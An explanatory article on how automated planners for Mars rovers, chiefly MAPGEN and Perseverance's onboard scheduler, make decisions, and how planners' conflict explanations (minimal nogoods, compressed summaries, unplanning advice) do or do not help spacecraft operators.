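# Explaining automated planners' decisions to spacecraft operators

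## What do spacecraft operators need to understand about an automated planner?

An automated planner is a program that works out which activities a spacecraft will carry out and when. NASA has used such planners since 2004 to help run Mars rovers, first the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, and later Perseverance, which landed in February 2021. A spacecraft's operators include engineers and the science planners who turn researchers' requests into a schedule. They have to approve what the automated planner produces, predict what it will do while the rover is out of contact, and account for the result afterwards. An explanation here is any message, display or answer that shows an operator why the automated planner placed, moved or dropped an activity.

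### One sol of rover operations

Rover teams do this work under time pressure. In *Mars Operations*, Lakdawalla explains that scientists can plan an orbiter's observations months ahead because navigators set its path long in advance, whereas a rover team cannot plan a day until data arrive on the rover's condition and the ground around it. Rover teams work in sols, Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. On Spirit and Opportunity, the communication cycle left 19.5 hours for all the work on Earth, according to Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, a paper on the mission's planning software.

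Engineers and scientists first use the downlink, the data the rover has sent back, to assess the rover's condition and surroundings. The scientists then choose objectives for the next sol and request observations. At this stage they have only rough guidance about energy and time, and the mission encourages them to request more than will fit so that the final plan makes full use of the rover's resources. Someone then has to cut the requests to fit. On Spirit and Opportunity, this was the job of a person called the Tactical Activity Planner, who merged the requests with the engineers' own needs (a heater test, for example) and used MAPGEN to build a detailed plan that obeyed the flight rules, the mission's rules for safe operation.

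The Tactical Activity Planner then presented the plan at a meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes. That person had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity, however much of it the software had built. Such plans involve a good deal of bargaining. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who had worked on Perseverance or its predecessor Curiosity. One described anticipating the arguments and proposing compromises early, so that everyone felt they had got something. A scientist whose observation has just been dropped from the plan will want a better reason than that the software left it out.

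After the plan is approved, the team translates it into commands, checks them and sends them to the rover. Sending the commands is called uplink. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical sol for Curiosity, which starts with a morning uplink and has three to five later passes when relay orbiters carry data back. Between those passes the rover operates on its own. If a drive stops short at noon, the team finds out from a later pass and can respond only in its next plan.

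### Activities, constraints and priorities

An activity is one unit of planned work, such as a drive, an image or a heating period. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the information that the scheduler for Perseverance, the Mars 2020 rover, receives about each activity. This includes the activity's priority, predicted duration and permitted start times, and any other activities that must succeed first. It also includes the equipment the activity occupies, the average rates at which it uses energy and data volume, and its use of shared capacities such as peak power.

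A constraint is a condition that the plan must meet. Some constraints apply to a single activity. For example, an activity may have to start between 10:00 and 11:00, follow the drive, or start only when the drill is stowed. Other constraints apply to the whole plan, such as never letting the battery's charge fall below a set minimum.

Resources are the limited things that activities use, and they run short in different ways. Two activities that both need the robotic arm cannot overlap, but the arm is free again once one has finished. Energy use is cumulative, so a long drive in the morning can leave too little energy for an image in the afternoon. Peak power, by contrast, matters only at the moment of use.

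The scheduler considers activities in order of priority, starting with number 1. This order matters a lot on Perseverance because the scheduler never moves or removes an activity it has already placed in the same run, so later activities get only the room that remains. The scheduler also adds necessary activities that no scientist requested, such as waking the rover's computer and warming up motors and instruments. It can therefore leave an image out of a plan because of the heating the image needs.

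Strictly speaking, a planner chooses activities and a scheduler gives them times, but one program often does both, and missions use the words loosely. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes Perseverance's "onboard planner" as an autonomous scheduler. Simple Planner is the mission's name for the whole system of flight software, ground tools and procedures. Here, neither "planner" nor "scheduler" refers to software that plots a route across the terrain, as generative AI did for two Perseverance drives in December 2025.

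Operators need to know whether a planner runs on the ground or on the spacecraft. A ground planner, such as MAPGEN or Perseverance's Copilot, produces a draft that people can inspect, alter or reject before anything reaches the spacecraft. An onboard planner keeps making changes after operators have handed the plan over. Perseverance has both, built on the same core algorithm. Its onboard planner entered regular use on 5 October 2023 (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*) and had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025 (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

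### Why plans leave slack

One reason to put a planner on the rover is that plans made on the ground leave time unused. Nobody can predict exactly how long a drive or an image will take, because light, terrain and the contents of the scene all affect it. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes how Curiosity's team handles this by dividing the sol into blocks, such as science before the drive, the drive itself, and imaging afterwards. Each block includes a margin in case the work runs over, and ends with a cleanup that stops anything still running before the next block begins. A fixed timetable needs these margins because without them one slow drive would overlap the activities scheduled after it.

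Agrawal and colleagues found from mission data that Curiosity's activities finished on average 28% sooner than predicted. At that rate, an activity predicted to take an hour finishes in about 43 minutes, and the rover waits out the rest of the hour plus any margin added to it.

It is harder to say how much time these cautious durations waste. Gaines and colleagues estimated that over 19 sols at Pahrump Hills, Curiosity had enough spare energy and unproductive waking time for another 72 hours of work, but cautious durations account for only part of that. The team often ran out of time to fill plans that covered several sols, and after a drive it needed new images before it could pick targets. On 41% of Curiosity's sols, the data arrived too late for a team working daytime hours on Earth to plan a full range of activity. A planner that reschedules activities on Mars doesn't choose targets for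 the scientists, but it can recover the waiting time, which is useful on a rover whose power supply weakens with age.

Moffi and colleagues illustrate the recovery with a drive. The plan allots a long period for heating the mechanisms before the rover moves, but they warm up early. Perseverance can then start driving immediately, whereas a rover on a fixed timetable would have to wait. If the drive also ends early, later observations move forward, and if energy and time remain, the rover can add an observation the team had marked as optional. In one case, a film of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them, and the scientist who commented on it was delighted. But the sol's activities no longer quite matched the plan that people had approved.

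### The operator's questions

While a plan is being developed, operators want to know why one activity is where it is and why another is missing. The missing activity is usually harder to explain. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when a scheduler puts an activity somewhere impossible, the user can generally look at the schedule and spot the constraint that somebody forgot to enter. When an activity is missing, there is nothing in the schedule to inspect. The cause may be its own start window, a more important activity that used the arm, an energy shortage that built up over the whole morning, or several of these together. Crosscheck, a tool for Perseverance's science planners, is mainly meant to explain why activities are missing.

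Before uplink, operators have to consider what the planner will do if the sol departs from the forecast. This is fairly easy with a fixed sequence of commands, which specifies what the spacecraft does and when. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a study of what onboard autonomy will require of ground teams, explains why it becomes difficult when operators send goals and priorities instead. Small differences in the state of the spacecraft or its surroundings can then lead to very different courses of action, all of which correctly carry out what the operators asked for. Operators therefore need some idea of the range of outcomes rather than a single predicted outcome.

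Experienced people can also misjudge what the rover will do on an ordinary sol. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), they may expect it to make a smart choice about saving heat or time awake, then find its behaviour surprisingly "dumb" because the software does not search for the best possible schedule. The paper's remedy is to train operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its constraints allow, even where that wastes energy. The nine in ten is a rule of thumb for teaching, not a measured rate.

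After downlink, operators need to know why the rover departed from the forecast. Under a fixed sequence, a mismatch between forecast and data suggests that something went wrong, but with an onboard planner it may only reflect normal rescheduling. Castano and colleagues also describe how a planner can hide a weakening component by rescheduling around it, because the sol still looks successful. Operators therefore have to reconstruct both what ran and why. The incidents Waldram lists from Perseverance's operations since October 2023 include cases in which an activity was not scheduled at the expected time although the planner could still fit it in.

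These questions call for different knowledge. An explanation of why an image dropped out of today's plan covers one run of the planner on one set of inputs. Even a good explanation may not let operators predict what the planner will do if tomorrow's drive ends early, because that depends on inputs nobody has seen yet.

### What an explanation might improve

An explanation could do an operator good in at least five ways, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

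| Outcome | What the operator gains | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding one decision | Can say correctly why the planner placed, moved or dropped a particular activity | A comparison of the operator's account with the planner's actual reasons |
| Repairing a plan | Can change the constraints so that the next run gives the desired schedule | The result of that run |
| Predicting new decisions | Can say in advance what the planner will do in a new case | Forecasts on record before the run, scored for accuracy |
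| Satisfaction | Finds the explanation clear and useful | The operator's own rating |
| Trust | Is willing to rely on the planner | Ratings, or how often the operator accepts and overrides its plans |

Developers tend to hope for several of these at once. Agrawal and colleagues expect Crosscheck to help users change constraints, gain confidence in the scheduler and build a model of how it behaves. These benefits may well occur together, but an operator can also gain one without the others. Hazelrig's rule of thumb could improve an operator's forecasts without explaining any single decision. Trust can also grow without much explanation. According to Waldram, trust developed on Perseverance once operators were used to writing constraints, developers had validated the ground model, and the mission was saving energy and time. Operators may reasonably come to rely on a planner that keeps delivering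 good sols without being able to predict what it will do on the next one.

Repair and prediction are especially easy to confuse, but a small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a scheduler takes activities in order of priority, gives each the earliest start its constraints allow, and never moves it afterwards. An operator enters a panorama (priority 1, 60 minutes, to start between 12:00 and 14:00) and a film of dust devils (priority 2, 30 minutes, to start between 12:00 and 12:30). Both need the camera mast. The scheduler puts the panorama at 12:00, which occupies the mast until 13:00, so the film can't start by 12:30 and is left out. An explanation tool correctly identifies the conflict between the film's start window and the use of the mast. When the operator allows the film to start as late as 13:30 and runs the scheduler again, it places the panorama at 12:00 and the film at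 13:00.

The operator concludes from this that wider windows help activities fit, but widening one activity's window can also push another out of the plan. The next sol's draft has a survey of an outcrop (priority 1, 45 minutes, to start between 11:00 and 13:00) and a low-sun image of a crater rim (priority 2, 20 minutes, to start between 10:00 and 10:15). Both again need the mast, and both fit, with the image at 10:00 and the survey at 11:00. To give the plan more room, the operator moves the survey's earliest start to 10:00 and predicts that both activities will stay in. But the scheduler places the survey first and puts it at 10:00. The mast is then busy until 10:45, so the scheduler leaves out the image, which had to start by 10:15.

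The tool's message about the first plan was accurate, and the operator understood it and acted on it properly. But the message described a clash between two constraints, while the second result was caused by the order in which the scheduler places activities. A schedule with both activities did exist, with the image at 10:00 and the survey at 10:20, but a scheduler that places the survey first and never moves it cannot find that schedule. The same was true on the first sol, when the film at 12:00 and the panorama at 12:30 would have met every original constraint, and nothing in the message indicated this. The explanation would have passed a test that ended with the first repair, and on a questionnaire that evening the operator might well have reported being satisfied and trusting the planner more than before.

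## Why did the Mars Exploration Rover team build plans piece by piece?

MAPGEN, the ground planner for Spirit and Opportunity, could plan a whole sol in one operation, but the Tactical Activity Planners rarely used it that way. They had to defend every plan at the approval meeting, and they found this easier when they had built the plan themselves, a few observations at a time, while the software checked and adjusted it.

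MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator) is an example of mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program each make some of the planning decisions. The operator directed the work and judged the plan's quality. The software kept the constraints satisfied in the background, but searched for places to put activities only when the operator asked.

### An editor joined to a constraint reasoner

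MAPGEN took three years and $3.25 million to develop, SpaceNews reported. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it largely by combining two programs they already had.

Several earlier missions had used APGEN, JPL's plan editor. It showed activities on a timeline, let the operator move them, simulated the plan to calculate quantities such as power use, and flagged broken flight rules. But it gave every activity a fixed time and could not represent a constraint between two activities, so the operator had to work out how to fix whatever it flagged. EUROPA, from Ames, added the ability to reason about such constraints. It treats the start and end of each activity as variables linked by constraints, and calculates which values the constraints allow.

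*MAPGEN Planner* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the difference using the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With passive checking, the operator can schedule the picture outside that window and learns afterwards that this breaks the constraint. When EUROPA enforces the constraint, the picture stops at the end of the window if the operator tries to drag it further.

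According to Bresina and colleagues, the new technology had to use APGEN as its front end to be accepted on the mission. MAPGEN therefore kept two databases, one for APGEN and one for the new technology, and a synchroniser copied changes in either one to the other. Another component handled rules specific to these rovers. APGEN's screen had no convenient way to enter constraints, so the developers wrote a separate program, the Constraint Editor.

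Operators needed the Constraint Editor because the scientists' requirements changed every sol. MAPGEN's model of the rover already contained general rules, such as that the onboard computer must be on during a drive, but it could not contain requirements nobody had thought of yet. *MAPGEN*, a paper written by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues after the landings, gives the example of a drive to a particular rock that must finish by 13:30 local Mars time. Scientists might also want two measurements within ten minutes of each other, or several readings of the atmosphere's opacity at least half an hour apart.

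### How time limits pass from one activity to another

EUROPA handled these timing constraints with a simple temporal network, which is a set of time points, such as the starts and ends of activities, and constraints on the gaps between them. Each constraint has the form *a* ≤ *y* − *x* ≤ *b*, where *x* and *y* are time points and *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest gaps allowed. Clock times fit the same form if one of the points is midnight, so "not before 10:15" means at least 615 minutes after midnight.

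Take an invented plan with two activities, where *I* is the start of imaging and *D* is the start of a drive:

- *I* ≥ 10:15 (imaging may start from 10:15)
- *D* − *I* ≥ 60 minutes (the drive must start at least an hour after imaging starts)
- *D* ≤ 12:00 (the drive must start by noon)

The constraints imply a latest start for imaging and an earliest start for the drive, though nobody has set either. Imaging can't start before 10:15, so the drive can't start before 11:15. The drive must start by 12:00, so imaging must start by 11:00. Imaging can therefore start between 10:15 and 11:00, and the drive between 11:15 and 12:00. Passing limits along the constraints is called propagation.

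Propagation also exposes contradictions. If imaging could not start until 11:15, the drive could not start until 12:15, 15 minutes after its deadline. In a real plan, a clash like this may involve a long chain of activities. MAPGEN's developers used the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that detects the clash as a loop of constraints whose limits sum to less than zero. Here the loop runs from midnight to the drive's deadline (+720 minutes), back to imaging (−60) and back to midnight (−675), for a total of −15.

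Every start time in a permitted range belongs to at least one valid schedule, but some combinations of start times are invalid. For example, imaging at 11:00 and a drive at 11:15 are each within range, yet they are too close together to be in the same schedule. So after the software fixes one start time, it has to recalculate the remaining ranges before it fixes another.

MAPGEN kept these ranges, so its plans were flexible. Each plan represented a set of valid schedules, and the operator's screen showed one of them.

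### Moving activities around

The most common way to change a plan was to drag an activity to a new time. In MAPGEN, this was normally a constrained move, which kept the activity within its permitted range and then adjusted everything that depended on it.

Suppose the screen shows imaging at 10:15 and the drive at 11:15, and the operator drags imaging to 10:45. The drive can now start only between 11:45 and 12:00, so MAPGEN moves it to 11:45. If the drive had been at 11:50, MAPGEN would have left it there. The operator can't drag imaging past 11:00, because any later start would push the drive past noon.

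MAPGEN chose 11:45 over 12:00, although both were valid, because 11:45 disturbed the plan less. It kept a reference schedule of each activity's preferred time and displayed the closest valid schedule. The operator's changes updated the reference, so they survived later adjustments unless they broke a constraint. The developers wanted the automation to feel unobtrusive, and operators do not want one new image to rearrange a morning's work they have just planned.

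The reference schedule did not have to obey the constraints, so operators could give activities rough times while they were still in the "hopper", a holding area for requested activities not yet in the plan. They could then ask MAPGEN to find a valid plan close to those times.

A simple temporal network cannot express an either-or choice, which some flight rules require. For example, a rule may forbid the rover from moving its arm while driving, so arm work must come either before or after the drive. The planner picked one order and added it as an extra constraint, which Bresina and colleagues call an expedient constraint.

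Expedient constraints could produce puzzling limits. Suppose the planner has put 30 minutes of arm work before the drive in the invented plan. When the operator drags the arm work later, it pushes the drive later too, until the drive reaches noon and can move no later. The arm work then stops at 11:30, even though it could run in the afternoon, after the drive. The limit comes from the planner's earlier choice to put the arm work first, which no scientist had asked for.

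To change the order of activities, an operator could drag one of them using a super-move, which temporarily took that activity and its supporting activities out of the plan. When the operator dropped the activity, the planner searched for a valid plan that put it as close as possible to the chosen time. For example, if the drive takes 45 minutes, the operator could drop the arm work at 13:00 and get a plan with the drive first. If the search failed, the plan stayed as it was. Bresina and colleagues note that users thought of the super-move as editing, although it was a small replanning operation.

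### Why operators avoided "plan all"

Operators could also choose how much of the plan to have MAPGEN fill in. "Plan all" gave the whole set of requests to the automated search. "Plan selected goals" inserted a chosen group of observations into the current plan. "Place selected goals" inserted one activity from the hopper as close as possible to a time the operator chose.

The automated search tried positions for activities and backed up when it reached a dead end. Such a search can run for a very long time, and operators needed an answer quickly. MAPGEN therefore limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and rejected the activity once it reached the limit. As a result, an activity could be left out of the plan even when there was room for it.

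Despite this shortcut, "plan all" did well by its own standard, producing plans with close to the largest possible number of science observations. Bresina and colleagues report that operators still rarely used it, and give two reasons.

One reason was that fully automatic plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. In early user tests, operators had already found such a plan too difficult to analyse in the time they had.

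The plans also did not account for much of what the scientists cared about. MAPGEN's constraints could require three atmospheric images to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not favor the widest spacing. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but not as near to noon as possible. Scientists also had views about which cuts would do the least harm when the requests did not all fit. Engineers cared about the pattern of energy use over the sol and how hard a plan would be to turn into commands. The developers did not think they could encode all of this. A plan with more observations could therefore be worse, and an operator would have had trouble defending it no matter how well they understood it.

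Operators mostly used "plan selected goals" repeatedly. The finished plan was similar to what "plan all" would have produced, but operators found the process more intuitive because they could understand and adjust each version before adding more goals. They also had a complete plan at almost any moment, which is useful when a deadline is approaching.

In an invented example, an operator plans a drive first, then the images needed after it, and then a set of atmospheric measurements, the last of which does not fit. At the meeting, the operator can explain that the team gave priority to the drive and its images, which left room in the sol for only some of the atmospheric work. "Plan all" might have produced the same schedule, but the operator would not have had this history to explain it.

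### Did building in steps replace explanation?

It is partly true that operators made up for the lack of explanations by building plans they already understood, but the evidence is thin. Bresina and colleagues, who developed MAPGEN, describe what they observed, but they do not count how often operators used each operation or test whether people understood a plan better after building it in steps. Their account is still fairly credible on the basic point, because they report that users passed over the most automated feature of the developers' own tool.

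The reasons for building plans in steps are harder to separate. It made plans easier to understand, but it also let operators apply preferences that the software lacked and gave them a usable plan early. Even with excellent explanations, operators might not have used "Plan all", because it would still have ignored those preferences. The only available figure for MAPGEN's benefits is an estimate by mission personnel, reported by SpaceNews, that the tool increased the science done by 20 to 40%. That estimate covers MAPGEN as a whole, so it doesn't show how much building plans in steps contributed.

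Later practice on the mission also suggests that explanation was only part of the reason the team built plans piece by piece. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team worked five years into the mission. By then, the team outlined each sol in an Excel spreadsheet before opening MAPGEN. This "skeleton plan" set out when the rover would be awake, when it would communicate and which periods were free for science. Scientists chose observations to fit those periods, and the team usually just constrained the observations to run one after another. Most of the time, the work left in MAPGEN amounted to inspecting the plan.

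At the start of the mission, planning a single sol's activities took up to four hours. Skeleton plans often took less than 15 minutes each to draw up, and with them the team could often plan as many as three sols in under 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues say the team used the spreadsheet because operators at that early stage of planning only wanted to know about waking time and power, and the full planning tool was more than they needed. People were also now deciding the plan's structure before the planner ran, which presumably left less of the planner's behaviour to explain, but that is not the reason Barrett and colleagues give.

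The constraints that let operators easily make small changes, such as sliding an observation earlier to fill a gap, made larger changes difficult. Moving an observation to a different sol broke constraints that the team had already entered. Barrett and colleagues say that people rarely asked for such changes because they were hard to make in the time available. MAPGEN always kept its plans free of violations, but users sometimes wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. The team also sometimes formally waived a flight rule, for example when analysis showed that it did not apply.

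Building in steps also left some of the planner's behaviour unexplained. Operators knew why they had added an observation, but the planner still chose its position and its order relative to other activities. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that activities jumping to new times for no apparent reason can be very disconcerting, even when the software is correcting a violation. Several MAPGEN developers co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their earlier account, but it also drew on the work of human-computer interaction specialists who had watched rover operations for ninety days. Some of those specialists were more critical in *The design of efficient ground software tools* (McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera, 2006), which argues that too little attention to how people would use the tool held back otherwise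 sound technology.

Aghevli and colleagues responded by giving operators control over the planner's corrections in the tools they built for the Phoenix lander and Curiosity. The new software listed violations and was meant to explain their causes, but it corrected them only when the operator selected "Fix Violations". It then marked every activity it had moved and showed what had changed, so the operator no longer had to work this out. The operator could also undo the result. The researchers still list explaining a plan to colleagues as something users must be able to do, so they evidently did not think that the experience of building a plan was enough.

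MAPGEN users also had questions they could not answer by adding activities one at a time. They wanted to know what they would have to remove to let the rover drive further, or which parts of a large panorama would fit when the whole panorama did not. Operators could try possible answers, but each trial took time, and a failed trial did not show them what to try next.

Before the landings, Ai-Chang and colleagues expected MAPGEN to explain its scheduling choices, and they listed explanations of planning failures as future work. After watching the tool in use, Bresina and colleagues called the need for better explanations their clearest lesson. They thought the most important explanations would tell an operator why an activity could not go into the plan at a particular time, or why it would not move past a certain point. Building the plan in steps could cause these failures, because a new activity's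 constraints often conflicted with ordering choices the planner had already made. MAPGEN could respond with a minimal nogood, a smallest set of constraints that cannot all be met together, but only the developers used this feature while building plans.

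## Why were MAPGEN's explanations of conflicts hard to use?

MAPGEN's minimal nogoods were accurate, but during planning they were often far too long. A single conflict could involve hundreds of constraints. Bresina and colleagues thought it obviously impractical to expect a Tactical Activity Planner under time pressure to read such a list, let alone understand it.

### A conflict small enough to read

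The invented plan with imaging and a drive shows what a nogood contains. Suppose the drive must now start by 11:00 instead of noon:

- *I* ≥ 10:15 (imaging may start from 10:15)
- *D* − *I* ≥ 60 minutes (the drive must start at least an hour after imaging starts)
- *D* ≤ 11:00 (the drive must start by 11:00)

The drive's earliest start is still 11:15, which is now 15 minutes too late. In the temporal network, this shortfall appears as a negative cycle, which the Bellman-Ford algorithm can detect. The cycle's limits are now +660, −60 and −615 minutes, which total −15. Adding the three inequalities cancels both start times and leaves 0 ≤ −15, which no schedule can satisfy.

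The three constraints form a minimal nogood because dropping any one removes the conflict. Without the deadline, the drive can start at 11:15. Without the one-hour gap, imaging can start at 10:15 and the drive at 10:30. Without the limit on imaging, imaging can start at 10:00 and the drive at 11:00. The total also gives the size of the conflict, since relaxing any one constraint by 15 minutes would resolve it.

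A minimal set contains no unnecessary constraints, but it can still be large. A loop of 200 constraints is minimal if removing any one of them breaks the loop.

MAPGEN's developers could find these loops but lacked a good way to present them. Two of the developers, Bresina and Morris (2006), point out in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* that a program can extract a nogood from a simple temporal network efficiently, whereas the same task is much harder for constraint problems in general.

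### Where the length came from

Operators did find nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor, the separate program for entering the scientists' requirements. Conflicts there involved only those requirements, which applied to whole activities, such as an image or a drive. The editor could therefore show the nogood unchanged, and operators could recognise every item in it.

Once planning began, a nogood could also include constraints that nobody on the team had entered. Bresina and Morris work through a conflict based on a real one from the mission. An operator tried to add a reading by the APXS, a spectrometer on the rover's arm. The scientists wanted this reading first, then a second APXS reading, then a measurement by the arm's Mössbauer spectrometer. Later in the sol, the rover had to communicate with an orbiter at a fixed time. The original nogood for this conflict had 49 constraints.

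Many of the constraints in MAPGEN's explanations came from expanding activities into steps. An operator would think of an APXS reading as one activity lasting 8 hours and 39 minutes, but MAPGEN modeled it as moving the arm, switching the instrument on, collecting data for eight hours and switching it off. Nine constraints linked these steps and determined the length of the whole activity. If that length contributed to a conflict, all nine appeared in the nogood, the set of incompatible constraints that MAPGEN gave as its explanation.

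Mutual exclusions, the rules against certain activities overlapping, added more constraints to the nogood. These rules often applied to individual steps within activities. In this case, the rover could not switch on the Mössbauer spectrometer while it was communicating with the orbiter. MAPGEN enforced such rules through its own hierarchy of subgoals, and the nogood also included the constraints between those subgoals.

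The nogood also included the planner's own ordering decisions. The planner had decided to switch on the Mössbauer spectrometer before the communication session, which left too little time for the new APXS reading. MAPGEN's screen did not show these decisions, so an operator could know every scientific requirement in the plan and still not know about the constraint that mattered most.

Building a plan piece by piece made it easier to understand, but also made such conflicts more likely, because MAPGEN started enforcing a new activity's constraints before looking for a place to put it. These conflicts were among the hardest for operators to understand.

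### Making a nogood shorter

Bresina and colleagues believed a short summary could convey the essential content of a long nogood, and proposed to produce one in stages.

The first step is to roll up expansions. If the steps inside an APXS reading matter only because they determine its length, the summary can give the length and omit the steps. In the example, this replaces nine constraints with one.

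The next step merges chains of durations and daily constraints (the requirements that scientists set for that sol) but keeps the planner's hidden ordering decisions separate. Suppose a 20-minute image must come before a 30-minute measurement, which must come before a drive. The summary can replace this chain with one constraint: the drive must start at least 50 minutes after the image starts. Operators should already know the durations and requirements behind that figure, so they lose little when these are merged.

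Judging by examples from the mission, these two steps typically shortened a nogood about tenfold, so a nogood of 300 constraints would still leave about 30 items to read.

Much of what remained came from the planner's ordering decisions, which could form chains through large parts of the plan. For example, the planner might place an arm measurement before a drive, the drive before a communication session, and the session before an image unrelated to the arm. Bresina and colleagues suggested replacing such a chain with one statement about the activities at its ends, in this case that the planner's ordering puts the arm measurement before the image.

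A statement like that may puzzle an operator who sees no reason for the two activities to be connected. The developers recognised this problem and proposed letting the user re-expand any part of a summary. The operator could then expand the statement about the arm measurement and the image to see the drive and the communication session between them, without expanding the rest.

The later version by Bresina and Morris labelled each constraint by its source and then combined neighbouring constraints that had the same source. They also simplified MAPGEN's model of the rover, removing levels of detail that planning did not need. In the APXS example, the simpler model reduced the nogood from 49 constraints to 30, and compression reduced it to nine:

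| Constraint | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The plan starts at a fixed time | fixed | Operator |
| The first APXS reading starts no earlier than the plan | no gap required | Scientists |
| The first APXS reading takes its full length | 8 h 39 min | Rover model |
| The second APXS reading follows the first | no gap required | Scientists |
| The second APXS reading takes its full length | 8 h 11 min | Rover model |
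| The Mössbauer measurement follows the second APXS reading | no gap required | Scientists |
| The rover moves the arm and switches on the Mössbauer spectrometer | 4 min | Rover model |
| The communication session comes after the switch-on | at least 7 min later | Planner |
| The communication session starts at a fixed time | 12 h 28 min after the plan starts | Operator |

The activities before the session need about 17 hours, but only about 12.5 are available. The operator can see this by adding up figures in the table. The reduction from the original nogood is a little over fivefold, less than the typical tenfold, and part of it came from simplifying the model.

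### Explaining why there is no room

Even a nogood of nine constraints forms a loop, and people do not usually think of a schedule as a loop. Bresina and Morris therefore turned the nogood into an explanation of why there was no room for the new activity, divided into what the activity needed and what in the existing plan prevented it.

In the APXS example, the first part of the explanation is that the second reading would have to start at least 8 hours and 39 minutes into the plan, to leave room for the new reading before it. The second part is that the second reading currently can't start later than about 4 hours and 7 minutes into the plan, because the planner has put the Mössbauer switch-on before the communication session. An operator can see that the second reading needs to move about four and a half hours later, and which decision prevents this.

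The explanation gives the new activity's constraints in full because they have just taken effect and are closest to the problem. For the existing plan, it spells out only the planner's ordering decisions. Bresina and Morris assumed that operators already had a mental picture of the plan's other constraints, but not of the ordering decisions, because the screen did not show them.

That seems sensible, although it depends on how well the operator remembers the rest of the plan. The wording also needed work. The program gave times as raw counts, such as 31159 after the start of the plan, and used internal labels, such as "MB_ON" for the Mössbauer switch-on. An operator in a hurry would have had to translate both.

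The method explained only conflicts that appeared as soon as MAPGEN started enforcing a new activity's constraints, which seemed to be a common source of confusion for operators. If an operator asked MAPGEN to find a place for an activity, the planner might try several positions and fail at each for a different reason. A full explanation would have to combine those reasons, and sometimes also describe a long search in which the planner tried to rearrange other activities. When MAPGEN rejected an activity only because the search had reached its effort limit, there might have been no conflict to explain.

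### Suggesting a repair

Even when an operator knew which ordering decision had caused a conflict, MAPGEN had no command for deleting that decision. The operator could "unplan" an activity by returning it to the hopper, but MAPGEN then added new ordering constraints to keep the remaining activities in their previous order, and these could again block the activity the operator was trying to add.

Bresina and Morris wrote a procedure for recommending what to unplan. It first finds every pair of activities in the nogood that cannot overlap. In the APXS example there are two pairs, because the Mössbauer measurement cannot overlap with the second APXS reading or with the communication session. The procedure then looks for a small set of activities that includes at least one from each pair. The Mössbauer measurement belongs to both pairs, so unplanning it is enough. In larger cases the procedure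 uses a fast approximation that may select up to twice as many activities as necessary.

The program therefore advised the operator to unplan the Mössbauer measurement, add the new APXS reading and then put the Mössbauer measurement back. The planner then fit both in by moving the Mössbauer measurement to after the communication session, so the operator did not have to give up anything already in the plan.

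The advice could fail in other cases, because removing one conflict might expose another, or because the planner's limited search might not find a valid plan. The program did not test a recommendation before showing it. Bresina and Morris did not want to spend much computing effort on repairs the operator might reject, and they thought operators would learn something by handling conflicts one at a time. If the advice failed, the program suggested temporarily switching off all the ordering decisions, moving the activities apart by hand and switching enforcement back on. If that failed too, someone would probably have to decide which activity to drop.

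Nobody had tested whether any of this helped operators. Bresina and Morris built it into a standalone copy of MAPGEN and were still checking how often its recommendations solved real problems from the mission. They wanted to run a user study, but very few people could take part, and they were busy running missions. The tenfold reduction therefore shows that the explanations were shorter, but not that operators understood them, repaired plans faster or became better at predicting the planner.

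### Which conflict should an operator see first?

A plan can contain several conflicts. The Constraint Editor showed the first one it found, waited for the user to fix it, and then showed the next. This approach is simple, but it can lead users to make unnecessary concessions.

Suppose the invented plan also includes arm work that can't start before 10:30, and the drive must start at least an hour after the arm work does. The drive now can't start before 11:30, so its 11:00 deadline conflicts with the arm work as well as with imaging. If the software shows only the imaging conflict, the scientists may agree to start imaging at 10:00, in poorer light. The operator then discovers the arm-work conflict and moves the drive's deadline to 11:30. That change alone would have resolved both conflicts, so the scientists could have kept their preferred imaging time.

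Bresina and colleagues considered two better ways to choose. The software could look for the conflict that is easiest to understand and fix, or point to constraints shared by several conflicts, such as the drive's deadline here. Both would require the software to list all the conflicts first. The number of nogoods can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the developers did not know whether listing them would be practical.

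Bresina and Morris describe a related problem. If an operator wants to add three activities that must run in sequence, and none of them fits, the program explains how to make room for each one separately. A single recommendation that makes room for all three would help the operator more.

### Questions about trade-offs

Operators also had questions they could not answer from even a short, well-chosen nogood. They wanted to know what they would have to remove or shorten to fit in another image. If they needed more time for the arm's instruments, they wanted a prioritized list of activities they could remove.

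A nogood shows which constraints clash, but not which activity the scientists would least mind losing. In the imaging example, the team could start imaging earlier, shorten the gap or delay the drive. Each change fixes the schedule, and the choice depends on what the images and the drive are for. The operator also needs to know whether the rest of the plan will still work afterwards, so choosing properly means comparing whole plans.

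Nogoods were also limited to temporal constraints, as Bresina and Morris explain. If a panorama did not fit because the rover lacked the energy to take it, a nogood could not show that energy was the problem or which frames the rover still had enough energy to take.

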